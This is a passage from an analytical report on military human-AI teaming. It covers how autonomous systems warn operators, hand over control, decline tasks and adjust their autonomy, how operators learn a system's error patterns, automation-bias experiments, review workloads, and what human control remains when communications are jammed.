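The operator can now treat the two levels differently. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always prevents the failure, and the unit loses 20 minutes when a task fails. Checking all 585 warnings takes 1,170 minutes and saves 1,800, a net gain of 630 minutes. Checking only the red ones takes 220 minutes and saves 1,200, a net gain of 980, because checking the amber warnings takes more time than it saves. A sensible display would sound an alarm for red and change the colour of an icon for amber, so the operator can look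 at it when there is time.

If a failure means losing a crew, however, even a 6% chance of one may justify an interruption. The right alarm threshold, like the competence boundary, depends on the purpose, so the commander should be able to change it for each mission.

Graded warnings are only as informative as the detector's scores. If those scores don't separate failures from successes, red and amber will mean the same thing. An overconfident system like the Air Force's experimental target recogniser would rarely show either colour. The best evidence so far that operators can use finer gradations of warning comes from McGuirl and Sarter's study, in which pilots who saw a running display of their aid's confidence had fewer stalls.

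Designers can also reduce interruptions by sending one warning about a shared cause instead of an alert for each case. A drone over snow might flag 200 images in an hour, but one message that recognition is unreliable until the drone leaves the snow would give the operator the same information. Similarly, a vehicle that re-estimates its chances of success after an unexpected event doesn't have to interrupt every time the estimate changes. It could interrupt only when the estimate falls below the level the commander set at the start and the operator can still act.

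### Handing over control

Sometimes the operator should respond to a warning by taking over, and designs vary in how much the machine helps determine who has control. In the simplest designs that the 2018 review describes, the machine reports problems and requests clarification. In others, it takes over a task under conditions people have agreed on beforehand, such as when the operator is overloaded, and returns control when the task is done. The most advanced designs compare the machine's abilities with the operator's to determine who should act.

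A handover takes time. The operator has to notice the request, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. For a moving vehicle,

warning distance needed = speed × (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

Suppose a supply vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and its operator, who has been watching something else, needs 3 seconds to notice an alert, 8 to understand it and 4 to act. The vehicle covers 150 metres in those 15 seconds. If its camera can't recognise a ditch until it is 60 metres away, any alert will come too late for the operator to act. The vehicle has to stop by itself and then signal the operator for help.

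The figures are invented, and the middle one is the hardest to estimate. Finding the right control may take a second or two, but understanding why a vehicle can't continue can take much longer, particularly if the operator last looked at it ten minutes ago. A display that keeps levels 1 and 2 up to date could shorten this part. Tests should time the whole process with an operator who is busy with other tasks, since someone waiting for the request will respond much faster than they would on a real mission.

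Every system also needs a safe fallback while it waits. A ground vehicle can stop, and a drone can circle or fly home. None of these is reliably safe in combat. A truck stopped on an open road, for example, is an easy target. The commander is better placed than the software to choose the fallback, and has time to do so before launch.

Operators also benefit from knowing exactly what they must take over. Van de Merwe and colleagues review one line of research in which a drone sent its operator messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". The operator then had two tasks to take over instead of the whole aircraft. Operators who got this kind of information had better awareness and less workload.

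### Adjusting the level of autonomy

Under adjustable autonomy, the amount a system may do without approval changes during the mission. For example, a drone might choose its own route in clear weather but need approval for each route change when there is fog. This seems a natural response to a competence boundary, since the system does less on its own as it nears its limit.

*Teammates Instead of Tools*, a paper on teams of people and several agents, cites evidence that an operator's workload can rise as an autonomous teammate becomes less reliable, because the operator takes more manual control. It also cites evidence that operators may neglect to monitor agents when unrelated work peaks. If one soldier supervises ten vehicles and they all enter the same fog, all ten may send help requests within a minute. If each request takes 15 seconds to handle, the soldier won't start on the last one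 until more than two minutes after the first arrived. A design that works for one vehicle can therefore fail for ten, so planners should limit how many vehicles in the same weather depend on one person.

Each change of autonomy also creates a new mode for the operator to track. The Patriot battalion's tactical director lost track of one such mode in 2003, and a launcher fired when he meant only to prepare it. The display should therefore always show the current level of autonomy and what the system will do next without approval. A single alert when the level changes isn't enough, because the operator may be looking elsewhere.

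### Declining a task

A system can also abstain from a whole mission before it starts. If ordered to search the forest, the desert drone might respond, "Expected accuracy 30%, below the 80% required. Send radar or a patrol." This is the best time to refuse because the commander still has alternatives and nobody has to take over in a hurry.

Steinfeld and Goodrich (2020), in *Assessing, Explaining, and Conveying Robot Proficiency for Human-Robot Teaming*, note that accurate expectations matter most when a robot is less capable than people assume. They also cite evidence that a robot's reports about its performance can change how people divide control with it. They regarded how a robot should communicate its competence as an open question.

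Refusals have the same false-alarm problem as warnings. If the vehicle that fails at 1 task in 100 declined every task that set off its detector, which has a 5% false-alarm rate, 495 of the 585 tasks it turned down would have gone well. Commanders would soon find a way to switch the feature off. They may also have good reasons to override a justified refusal, because a drone that is right 30% of the time can be better than nothing if the only alternative is to walk into the forest with no information. So for most tasks the system should probably recommend strongly against proceeding but let a named person overrule it, and show the expected accuracy on the screen when they do. A stop that is harder to overrule makes sense where a mistake can't be undone, as with a strike on a target whose file is years out of date.

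### A 2025 model that adjusts autonomy continuously

Maathuis and Cools (2025) try to combine several of these ideas in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*. In their co-learning model, a person and an AI system learn from each other during a mission, the AI gives a confidence level and a rationale for each decision it proposes, and the AI's authority rises or falls with conditions. They write the model as equations for six quantities: the person's expertise and workload, the AI's competence and authority, shared awareness, and trust.

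The equation for authority is

rate of change of *U* = 0.45 *T* + 0.35 *S* − 0.25 *σ*

Here *U* is the AI's authority, *T* is the operator's trust, *S* is shared awareness and *σ* is the uncertainty of the environment. Maathuis and Cools chose the weights for their example, which starts with *T* = 0.40, *S* = 0.25 and *σ* = 0.35, so authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18.

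The model was tested on a hypothetical cyberattack that would disable an air-defence network in a coastal city for an hour. A planner and an AI assistant had to weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians, such as lost data links to hospitals. In the simulation, trust and authority rose for the first 30 minutes and then collapsed. The military advantage outweighed the harm for only 44% of the planning period, so the model's output was to delay, abort or replan.

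Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective, but their simulation involved no operators and no real AI system. Its results depend on the equations and the chosen numbers, and different numbers could have led to a different conclusion. The simulation offers no evidence that people would rely on an AI more appropriately under this scheme.

The equations have problems of their own:

- **The brake is weak.** Maathuis and Cools intend authority to fall whenever uncertainty spikes. With the starting values, trust and awareness together contribute 0.2675. If uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, as the other quantities appear to, it can subtract at most 0.25. Authority would keep rising even at maximum uncertainty until trust or awareness fell.
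- **Trust raises authority directly.** An operator who trusts the AI too much would give it more power. The AI's own confidence, which the paper lists among the things that should set its autonomy, doesn't appear in this equation at all.
- **The workload equation runs backwards.** As printed, it subtracts the share of work that the person still does by hand, so doing more by hand lowers the person's workload. The accompanying text describes the opposite, and the error may be only a misplaced sign.
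- **The simulated advantage depends partly on the AI's authority.** Disabling an air-defence network is worth the same to the attacker however much authority the planning software has.

The model also has a debatable safety rule that cuts the AI's authority and slows the flow of tasks when the operator's workload passes a threshold. This guards against an overloaded operator approving things unread, but it gives the operator more to do unless the tasks can be slowed, which an enemy may prevent. The designs in the 2018 review instead let the machine take over when the operator is overloaded. Which rule is safer probably depends on whether the machine is still inside its competence boundary, and neither rule checks that.

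Experiments on co-learning have had mixed results. In one cited by Maathuis and Cools, van den Bosch and colleagues gave people and robots structured ways to learn from each other in a simulated search-and-rescue task. The people came to understand their robot partners better, but the teams did not necessarily perform better.

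## Can training and experience teach operators a system's limits?

Operators can learn where a system fails by working with it, even if the system never reports its limits. But its failures have to follow a pattern that operators can spot, and the software has to stay the same long enough for what they learn to be useful.

### Errors that follow a simple rule

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this kind of learning with an online game in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019). Players decided whether boxes on an assembly line were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead press a button that always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, always accepting its answer also earns nothing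 on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so players had to learn when Marvin was wrong to make money. They could not learn to judge the boxes without Marvin, because the researchers had assigned the defects at random.

Players scored higher when Marvin failed on a single kind of box, such as red squares, than when it failed on two kinds, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell when the boxes had more visible features, which gave players more possible rules to consider.

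Marvin failed on all small circles, but one player first learned to distrust it only on small red ones and then lost money on small blue ones. Most of the player's mistakes came before round 45, and the player worked out only later that colour didn't matter. A drone crew could similarly learn to distrust detections in one snowy valley and still trust them in the next.

Players also needed Marvin's errors to be consistent. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the boxes that fitted the rule and never on the others, players still improved with practice. When it failed on 85% of the boxes that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share of players choosing correctly stayed close to 50%. This may be partly because players had less to gain from trusting Marvin on the boxes outside the rule, where accepting its answer now earned them 1 cent on average instead of 4.

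Real target recognisers probably resemble that last case. The desert drone makes mistakes over sand too, though fewer than in the forest. The game was also easier than military work because players found out immediately whether each decision was right. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who tried and failed to learn. The evidence is still thin, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

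Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if people can learn its errors more easily, but in war the enemy can learn those errors too.

### When an update moves the errors

An update can make software more accurate and still make the human-AI team perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which players handled 150 boxes with an AI called Marvin, whose accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. For one group, the updated Marvin made errors on only some of the boxes it used to get wrong, for example small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and the players did better. For another group, the update introduced errors on boxes that Marvin used to get right, and these players did worse than people who kept the old, less accurate version.

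The researchers measure this with a compatibility score:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose a drone's software labels 100 vehicles, 20 of them in snow. The operator has learned to check the labels for the vehicles in snow and accept the rest.

| Version | Right out of 100 | Where it fails | Wrong labels accepted | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | All 20 in snow | 0 | – |
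| Compatible update | 85 | 15 of the 20 in snow | 0 | 1 |
| Incompatible update | 85 | 15 of the 80 elsewhere | 15 | 65/80 = 0.81 |

The two updates are equally accurate. After the second one, though, the operator keeps the habits that worked very well the day before, and so checks the labels that are now right and accepts the ones that are now wrong.

Ordinary retraining can make a model fail on cases it used to get right. When Bansal and colleagues trained a model that predicts hospital deaths on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. By that measure, the new version failed on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Most updates add much less data, so they may cause less disruption.

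Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases the old version got right. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the first gains in compatibility with the old version reduced accuracy only slightly, while later ones reduced it more. An army could also ask its supplier to list, with each update, the conditions in which the new version fails and the old one didn't, so that crews could practise on those cases first. The contractors who retrained Maven's models overnight for Ukraine may well have improved them a lot, but analysts could not have learned the new errors by morning.

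### F-16 pilots and the ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began using the system in routine operations in 2014, and researchers studied pilots' trust in it from the test flights onwards.

The predecessor to Auto-GCAS only warned the pilot to pull up. According to a former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep, the warnings usually came late or when the aircraft was already very low, and some were false. A false warning is irritating, but a false activation of Auto-GCAS takes control of the aircraft from a pilot who may be flying low on purpose.

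*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) found that test pilots' trust depended on an algorithm that didn't activate needlessly, a recovery manoeuvre like the one they would have flown themselves, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. All three gave the pilots evidence they could check. A pilot knows at once that a pull-up was unnecessary, but a drone crew may never find out that a detection was false.

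Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. A survey of 142 operational pilots, taken shortly after Auto-GCAS entered service, found that pilots' use of the system was strongly related to how useful they thought it was.

Most pilots will never need the system to save them, so they have to judge its usefulness partly from what happened to others. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the system's first credited save of an F-16, in Syria. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart, and the Air Force says the system saved both. The Nevada cases are persuasive because an unconscious pilot can't recover the aircraft.

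But reports of saves show only that Auto-GCAS can work, which gives pilots a good reason to leave it on but doesn't help them predict when it will fail. That matters less than it would for target recognition, because Auto-GCAS acts by itself and the pilot doesn't have to decide whether to believe it. High trust without knowledge of the limits would be more dangerous for a commander deciding whether to believe a system that has identified a suspected missile launcher.

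Experience in service can also improve the system. Air Force Reserve Command reports that a flight test squadron tests fixes for problems found in the field and is working on a version that also avoids mid-air collisions. Each change gives pilots something new to learn, although a good recovery looks much the same to them in every version.

### Measuring trust in the cockpit

Interviews and surveys record what pilots say about a system. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which developed software for dogfights, also tried to measure trust from pilots' behaviour in flight. In the early flights, as DARPA described them in 2021, a safety pilot in the front of a two-seat jet trainer carried out the software's commands. The pilot in the back, to whom the software seemed to be flying the plane, worked on a battle-management task. Sensors recorded the back-seat pilot's physical responses, and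 the researchers looked at how often the pilot glanced outside to check on the flying.

A pilot who stops looking outside may trust the software or may be busy. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers would also have to see whether the pilot checked more often when the software was flying badly. DARPA's 2021 description gave no figures for how trust changed, so it is better evidence that such measurements are possible than that pilots learned the software's limits.

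### Operators as handlers

Wood argues that military human-machine teaming should be based on familiarity, because many AI systems are too opaque to explain fully. Wood compares the operator to the handler of a combat assault dog, who can't inspect the dog's reasoning but has trained with it long enough to sense when it is likely to misbehave.

Operators would take part in a system's development, learning what data it trains on, watching the mistakes it makes and trying to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it, and would be responsible for the result. After a failure, they would help technicians find the cause and have some say in any retraining.

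The advice about early training is good whether or not the comparison with dogs holds. An operator who has fooled a recogniser with a snow-covered truck is likely to remember that limit, and Hawley similarly wanted Patriot crews to learn from difficult cases. But the advice would be hard to follow for a large language model, because a company usually trains it long before any staff officer sees it.

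The comparison itself is weaker, partly for reasons Wood lists. Dogs make mistakes because of fear or frenzy, while AI systems fail because of programming errors, bad or poisoned data, or electronic attack, so handlers would have to look for different cues. This is a serious problem because a dog handler's intuition is mostly the ability to read cues. A frightened dog usually looks frightened, but the Air Force's experimental target recogniser gave no such sign when it was mostly wrong.

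Military systems may also be networked, so one fault can spread to many vehicles at once. Wood concludes that these systems need closer ties to their handlers than animals do. But the Army wants one soldier to control many vehicles, which makes close ties harder to form.

Handlers may also become too attached to their robots. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot, although robots are partly meant to be expendable. Wood proposes pairing the handler with the software, which can move to a new vehicle when the old one is destroyed. That might help with attachment, but the handler would still have to relearn the software after an incompatible update.

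Wood also observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about animal behaviour. Wood uses this example to argue that trust comes more from familiarity than from technical knowledge. It could equally show that familiarity makes people overconfident, and Wood acknowledges that owners don't always predict their pets' behaviour as well as experts do. Wood presents the approach as a sketch. An experiment comparing handlers with conventionally trained operators would show whether the handlers' "gut feelings" are reliable.

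*A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot's article in War on the Rocks, also compares the job to dog handling. The pilot tested collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters, and found that their behaviour could be both correct and unexpected. Aircrews normally treat a surprise as a malfunction. With these aircraft, a sudden turn might distract an enemy fighter or lead to a collision with a friendly one. An operator who stops every surprising manoeuvre loses much of the benefit of autonomy.

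This makes the limits harder to learn, because surprise is no longer a reliable sign of error. The pilot wants an "agent manual" to rate each task by how hard it is for the software, give the risk as a probability and account for how much attention the operator can spare. The proposal is sensible, but somebody would have to measure those probabilities, so the handler's familiarity wouldn't be enough.

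### Doctrine, training and permissions

RAND's 2025 study examined the obstacles to pairing Army soldiers with AI on specific tasks and recommended ways to overcome them, so that systems fit the soldiers who work with them. It sets a high standard for a good team, citing the best small units, where soldiers can recognise each other by silhouette and gait in the dark, and the best staffs, which absorb their commander's style over time. Soldiers and staffs gain this knowledge through long contact with the same people.

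The debate became more urgent in the Air Force in 2026. The service plans to acquire more than 150 collaborative combat aircraft by the end of the decade, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI From the Battlefield to the Back Office*. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents.

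Much of the training under discussion is general. Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026) describes a team of about 100 people preparing a course to give everyone basic AI literacy. Stassis's *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026) covers a separate RAND report, which proposes certificates that people can build up over time. Such courses can teach an officer that language models invent facts, but not where this month's version of a planning tool goes wrong, and that knowledge would be out of date after the next update anyway.

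A simulator can show a pilot fifty failures in an afternoon without losing an aircraft. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall sees simulations and exercises as key to operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). But if a simulator's purpose is to increase trust, its designers may be tempted to leave out most of the failures.

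In *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026), Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the defence company Epirus, describes a path for counter-drone defences in which people start in the loop and move out of it as trust grows. There is a case for this, since attacks by many drones can leave only seconds to respond. However, operators who no longer approve each action see fewer of the system's mistakes. They therefore gain less of the experience that may have justified giving the system more freedom, even though an update or a new enemy tactic may have made their earlier experience obsolete.

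### Why using a system may not reveal its limits

People can come to trust automation much faster than they can learn how often it fails. In *Do you trust me?*, drivers spent only a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself. When the car then swerved to avoid a sudden hazard, most of them didn't intervene. The researchers inferred trust from this inaction and didn't ask about it, so some drivers may have been too slow to react. Still, drivers can learn almost nothing about rare failures in a couple of hours.

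If a system fails with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance that an operator sees at least one failure in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, a crew that uses it 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. To have a 95% chance, the crew would need about 3,000 uses, or 300 days at ten uses a day. If the supplier updates the software every 30 days, the crew has only a 26% chance of seeing a failure in any one version. Seeing one failure is rarely enough for the crew to work out which conditions make the system fail.

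Operators can also miss the chance to learn a system's limits when they override it. Drivers quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* took over because they expected their car to fail, and then couldn't tell whether it would have handled the situation. Similarly, an officer who rejects a recommended strike can't tell whether the rejection was correct unless someone later finds out what was at the target, so underreliance can persist for years.

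Exercises can show operators failures that they wouldn't see in ordinary use, but only if the exercises are messy enough to cause them. In DASH-3, the company behind the best tool had tidied the data beforehand, so planners who watched the tool succeed learned little about how it handles contradictory reports. Crews also take their experience with them when they change jobs, and Patriot operators changed jobs before they became proficient.

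Pooling experience would help with several of these problems. A fault in networked software is dangerous because every copy may have it, but that also means one crew's discovery can warn all the others. If 100 crews each use the same version 30 times, together they should see about three of the 1-in-1,000 failures, while any single crew has a 97% chance of seeing none. Someone has to recognise those failures, collect the reports and send them out before the next update. According to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*, Air Force Materiel Command's new AI plan includes a way to capture lessons learned, but only in the last of four phases. Crews would benefit from it as soon as they start using the software.

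## Do warnings still work under time pressure, heavy workload and lost communications?

Even a crew that has learned a system's limits may have to apply that knowledge in a few seconds, with dozens of recommendations waiting or the radio link down. Researchers expect such pressure to increase automation bias, and it can also leave operators no time to check the machine's output even when they want to.

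### Seconds to identify an aircraft

Most experiments on automation bias have been small, and few have used a military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or "still undergoing testing".

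As participants' background in AI increased, their reliance on the AI first rose and then fell. The table shows the estimated chance that participants changed their answer after AI advice.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
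| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

This fits Horowitz and Kahn's theory that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot can tell when to question it. But the table counts changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so it measures reliance rather than automation bias. The evidence for better judgment comes from participants who had done badly in practice rounds. Among them, those with the least AI background were right about half the time when they switched to the algorithm's answer, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. Few participants were at the top of the knowledge scale, since only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

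Telling people that an algorithm was "still undergoing testing", a simple statement of its limits, had little effect. They were less than two percentage points more likely to change their answer when told instead that it had been tested extensively.

Military training may make people more attentive to such labels. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier study. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for one still undergoing testing, while the label made almost no difference to the public group. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public. The comparison can't show that training caused these differences, because the cadets had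 chosen an army career and did the task three years later, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make underreliance the bigger problem. That figure is doubtful. The paper says it covers only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but it counts 516 rounds for the cadets, about as many as expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the figure does include all those rounds, it counts cadets who were already right, and kept their answer when the AI agreed, as having rejected its advice.

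### A wrong assistant and a 30-second limit

Every round with advice in those experiments had a time limit, so they can't isolate the effect of the limit. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania preprint, compared people with and without a time limit. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. They could consult ChatGPT, but hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, at random.

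In the first experiment, which had no time limit, people who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access to it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half the assistant's answers were wrong.

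The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit didn't make people who consulted the assistant more likely to follow its wrong answers, which they did 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. But on puzzles where the assistant was wrong, the accuracy of its regular users fell from 20% to 12% under the limit. Accuracy without the assistant also fell, from 47% to 33%.

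The pooled results of all three experiments suggest why. The time limit mainly made people less likely to find the right answer themselves. People who rejected a wrong answer from the machine went on to find the right one about 75% of the time without the limit, but about 30% of the time with it, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

Shaw and Nave didn't test warnings, since they gave participants no information about the assistant's reliability. In their third experiment, paying participants for correct answers and telling them immediately whether each answer was right raised their rejection of wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Soldiers are already motivated to be right, but they rarely get such immediate feedback.

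### How many seconds each recommendation gets

A unit can work out in advance whether its reviewers will have time to use a warning:

seconds per recommendation = 3,600 × R × u / N

Here *R* is the number of reviewers on duty, *u* is the share of their time they can spend on review, and *N* is the number of recommendations per hour. Four reviewers who spend half their time on review have 7,200 seconds an hour between them.

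Suppose a reviewer needs 10 seconds to look at an image and 4 seconds to read a warning that snow has degraded recognition and that the label needs checking with radar. The radar check takes another 90 seconds.

| Recommendations per hour | Seconds for each | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 | Look, read the warning and check with radar |
| 240 | 30 | Look and read the warning |
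| 480 | 15 | Look and read the warning, with a second to spare |
| 720 | 10 | Look |
| 1,440 | 5 | Approve or reject without a proper look |

The reviewers can't act on every warning once there are more than about 70 recommendations an hour, though they can still read every warning until there are about 510. Between those two rates, they could correctly repeat what a warning said and still not have time to do what it recommends.

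Selective warnings help a great deal. If only one recommendation in ten carries the warning, the average case takes 19.4 seconds and the four reviewers can handle about 370 an hour. When the drone reaches the snowy forest and every recommendation carries the warning, they can handle only about 70, so their capacity drops by four-fifths just as the software crosses its competence boundary. If 300 recommendations an hour keep arriving, the backlog after one hour will take more than three hours to clear, and by then most vehicles will have moved. Software should withdraw recommendations that nobody has reviewed in time, so that a tired officer isn't tempted to approve them in bulk.

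Staff cuts reduce *R*. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. If those 20 worked in three shifts, spent half their time on review and received 5,000 targets a day, the rate Manson gives for Maven as a whole, they would have about 58 seconds for each target. This estimate combines figures from different settings, so it doesn't describe any real unit. But some of the people the software replaces would have had time to question its output.

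### One operator and many drones

The same reasoning applies when one operator supervises several drones. Suppose each drone asks for help six times an hour and each request takes 40 seconds. Ten drones then take up 2,400 seconds, or 67% of the operator's hour. This appears to leave a comfortable margin, but requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard queueing formula gives

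average wait = time per request × load / (1 − load)

where the load is the share of the hour taken up.

| Drones | Load | Average wait before the operator responds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 20 seconds |
| 10 | 67% | 80 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 14 | 93% | 9 minutes 20 seconds |

With ten drones, a warning waits 80 seconds for the operator. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 1.6 kilometres in that time, so many warnings will reach the operator too late. Adding four drones makes the wait seven times as long, although the operator still isn't busy all the time. If snow doubles the number of requests from ten drones, handling them takes 133% of the operator's time, so the queue never clears.

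### Target volume and jamming in Ukraine

An opinion piece in the national-security publication The Cipher Brief argues that the war in Ukraine is eroding the conditions that make human review meaningful. Ukraine's Avengers software, which searches drone and camera video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets, but the piece warns that exhausted staff may end up "rubber-stamping" them.

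The total alone doesn't show that this is happening. It averages about 71 targets an hour, which would give a single reviewer 50 seconds per target, or ten reviewers more than eight minutes each. But fighting comes in bursts. If half of the week's targets appeared in ten hours, each of the ten reviewers would have one minute per target. The same piece reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. If seven of the ten reviewers were lost, the remaining three would have 18 seconds per target.

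Jamming weakens the operator's review of a strike by cutting the link to the drone. According to The Cipher Brief, militaries mostly use autonomy to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions and steer the last stretch to a target, rather than to choose targets. The operator still chooses the target, but that choice may be out of date by the time the drone strikes. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a truck, and jamming cuts the link when the drone is a kilometre away. At 25 metres per second, the drone flies alone for 40 seconds. During that time, the operator can't see whether civilians have walked up to the truck, or be warned if the drone loses sight of it and follows another.

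### What remains when the link is lost

Once communications are lost, the operator can influence the drone only through instructions given before launch. These usually restrict where it may go, how long it may search and what it may attack.

| Limit | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay within a box 3 km by 4 km | The drone misjudges its own position |
| Time | Stop searching after 20 minutes | Civilians or friendly troops arrive sooner |
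| Target type | Attack only tanks | The software takes a tractor or a decoy for a tank |

The area limit may fail when the link does, because an enemy who jams the link can also jam satellite navigation. If the drone then falls back on dead reckoning, as the receiver on the *Royal Majesty* did, an unmeasured wind of 5 metres per second will carry it 3 kilometres off course in ten minutes, while its software would still place it inside the permitted area. The time limit is the most dependable of the three because a clock needs no outside signal, and a short time limit also limits the drift. The target limit depends entirely on the recogniser, so a careful commander would permit attacks only over terrain and in weather for which the recogniser has been tested.

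An enemy can also exploit what a drone does when it loses its link to the operator. If every drone flies home, the enemy can stop an attack just by jamming the link. If every drone carries on attacking, the enemy can jam the link to remove the operator and then show the drones decoys. A compromise is to let a drone without a link keep observing but not fire. It would lose some targets, but it could bring back its images and warnings for someone to review.

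### Would "meaningful human command" help?

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose making such advance directives the main form of human authority over military robots. They argue that the usual standard, "meaningful human control", assumes a machine with little autonomy and an operator who manages every step. They base their proposal on mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, desired outcome and acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to proceed.

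This has the advantage of asking for human judgment before the mission, when a warning is easiest to act on, and it suits operations that are likely to lose the link. However, a human subordinate understands the purpose behind an order. A lieutenant told to block a road against an armoured column would probably let a bus full of refugees through, whereas a robot would do so only if its designers or commander had provided for buses. Hepworth and colleagues partly concede this, since they rate machines' ability to meet several principles of mission command as "Yes and No", depending on the context.

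A risk threshold set in advance also depends on the accuracy of the machine's self-assessment, so a system like the Air Force's overconfident recogniser could meet it and still be mostly wrong. Mission command includes monitoring progress, which is impossible without a communications link. The proposal is based on military doctrine, earlier research and an illustrative scenario, so it still needs trials in which commanders write directives and conditions then change. It seems best suited to deciding which missions a machine should be given.

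### The dispute over tempo

*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions". But witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the military's approach was like sprinting with scissors.

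Others think slowing down is itself dangerous. A separate opinion piece in The Cipher Brief calls human review "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage" against an enemy whose machines act without it. It argues that reviewers add little unless they redo the machine's work, which cancels much of the benefit of using the machine. Its figures come from cyber defence, where, according to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell from a year in about 2021 to less than a day in 2026. The piece does not call for a rush to full autonomy in lethal decisions, and cyber figures are weak evidence about such decisions.

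The case for speed is stronger in air defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptors can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot, and the opinion piece on Ukraine argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could cost more lives. That argument is persuasive when only enemy drones are in the sky, but the Patriot crew that shot down the friendly Tornado also thought it had no time to wait.

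In the commentary *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, but wants people to keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat. His own experience shows that human judgment can fail too. In Afghanistan in 2009, every report he received pointed to the enemy, so he authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks the outcome might have been different if software had flagged contradictions between the reports, which it can do without making the decision itself.

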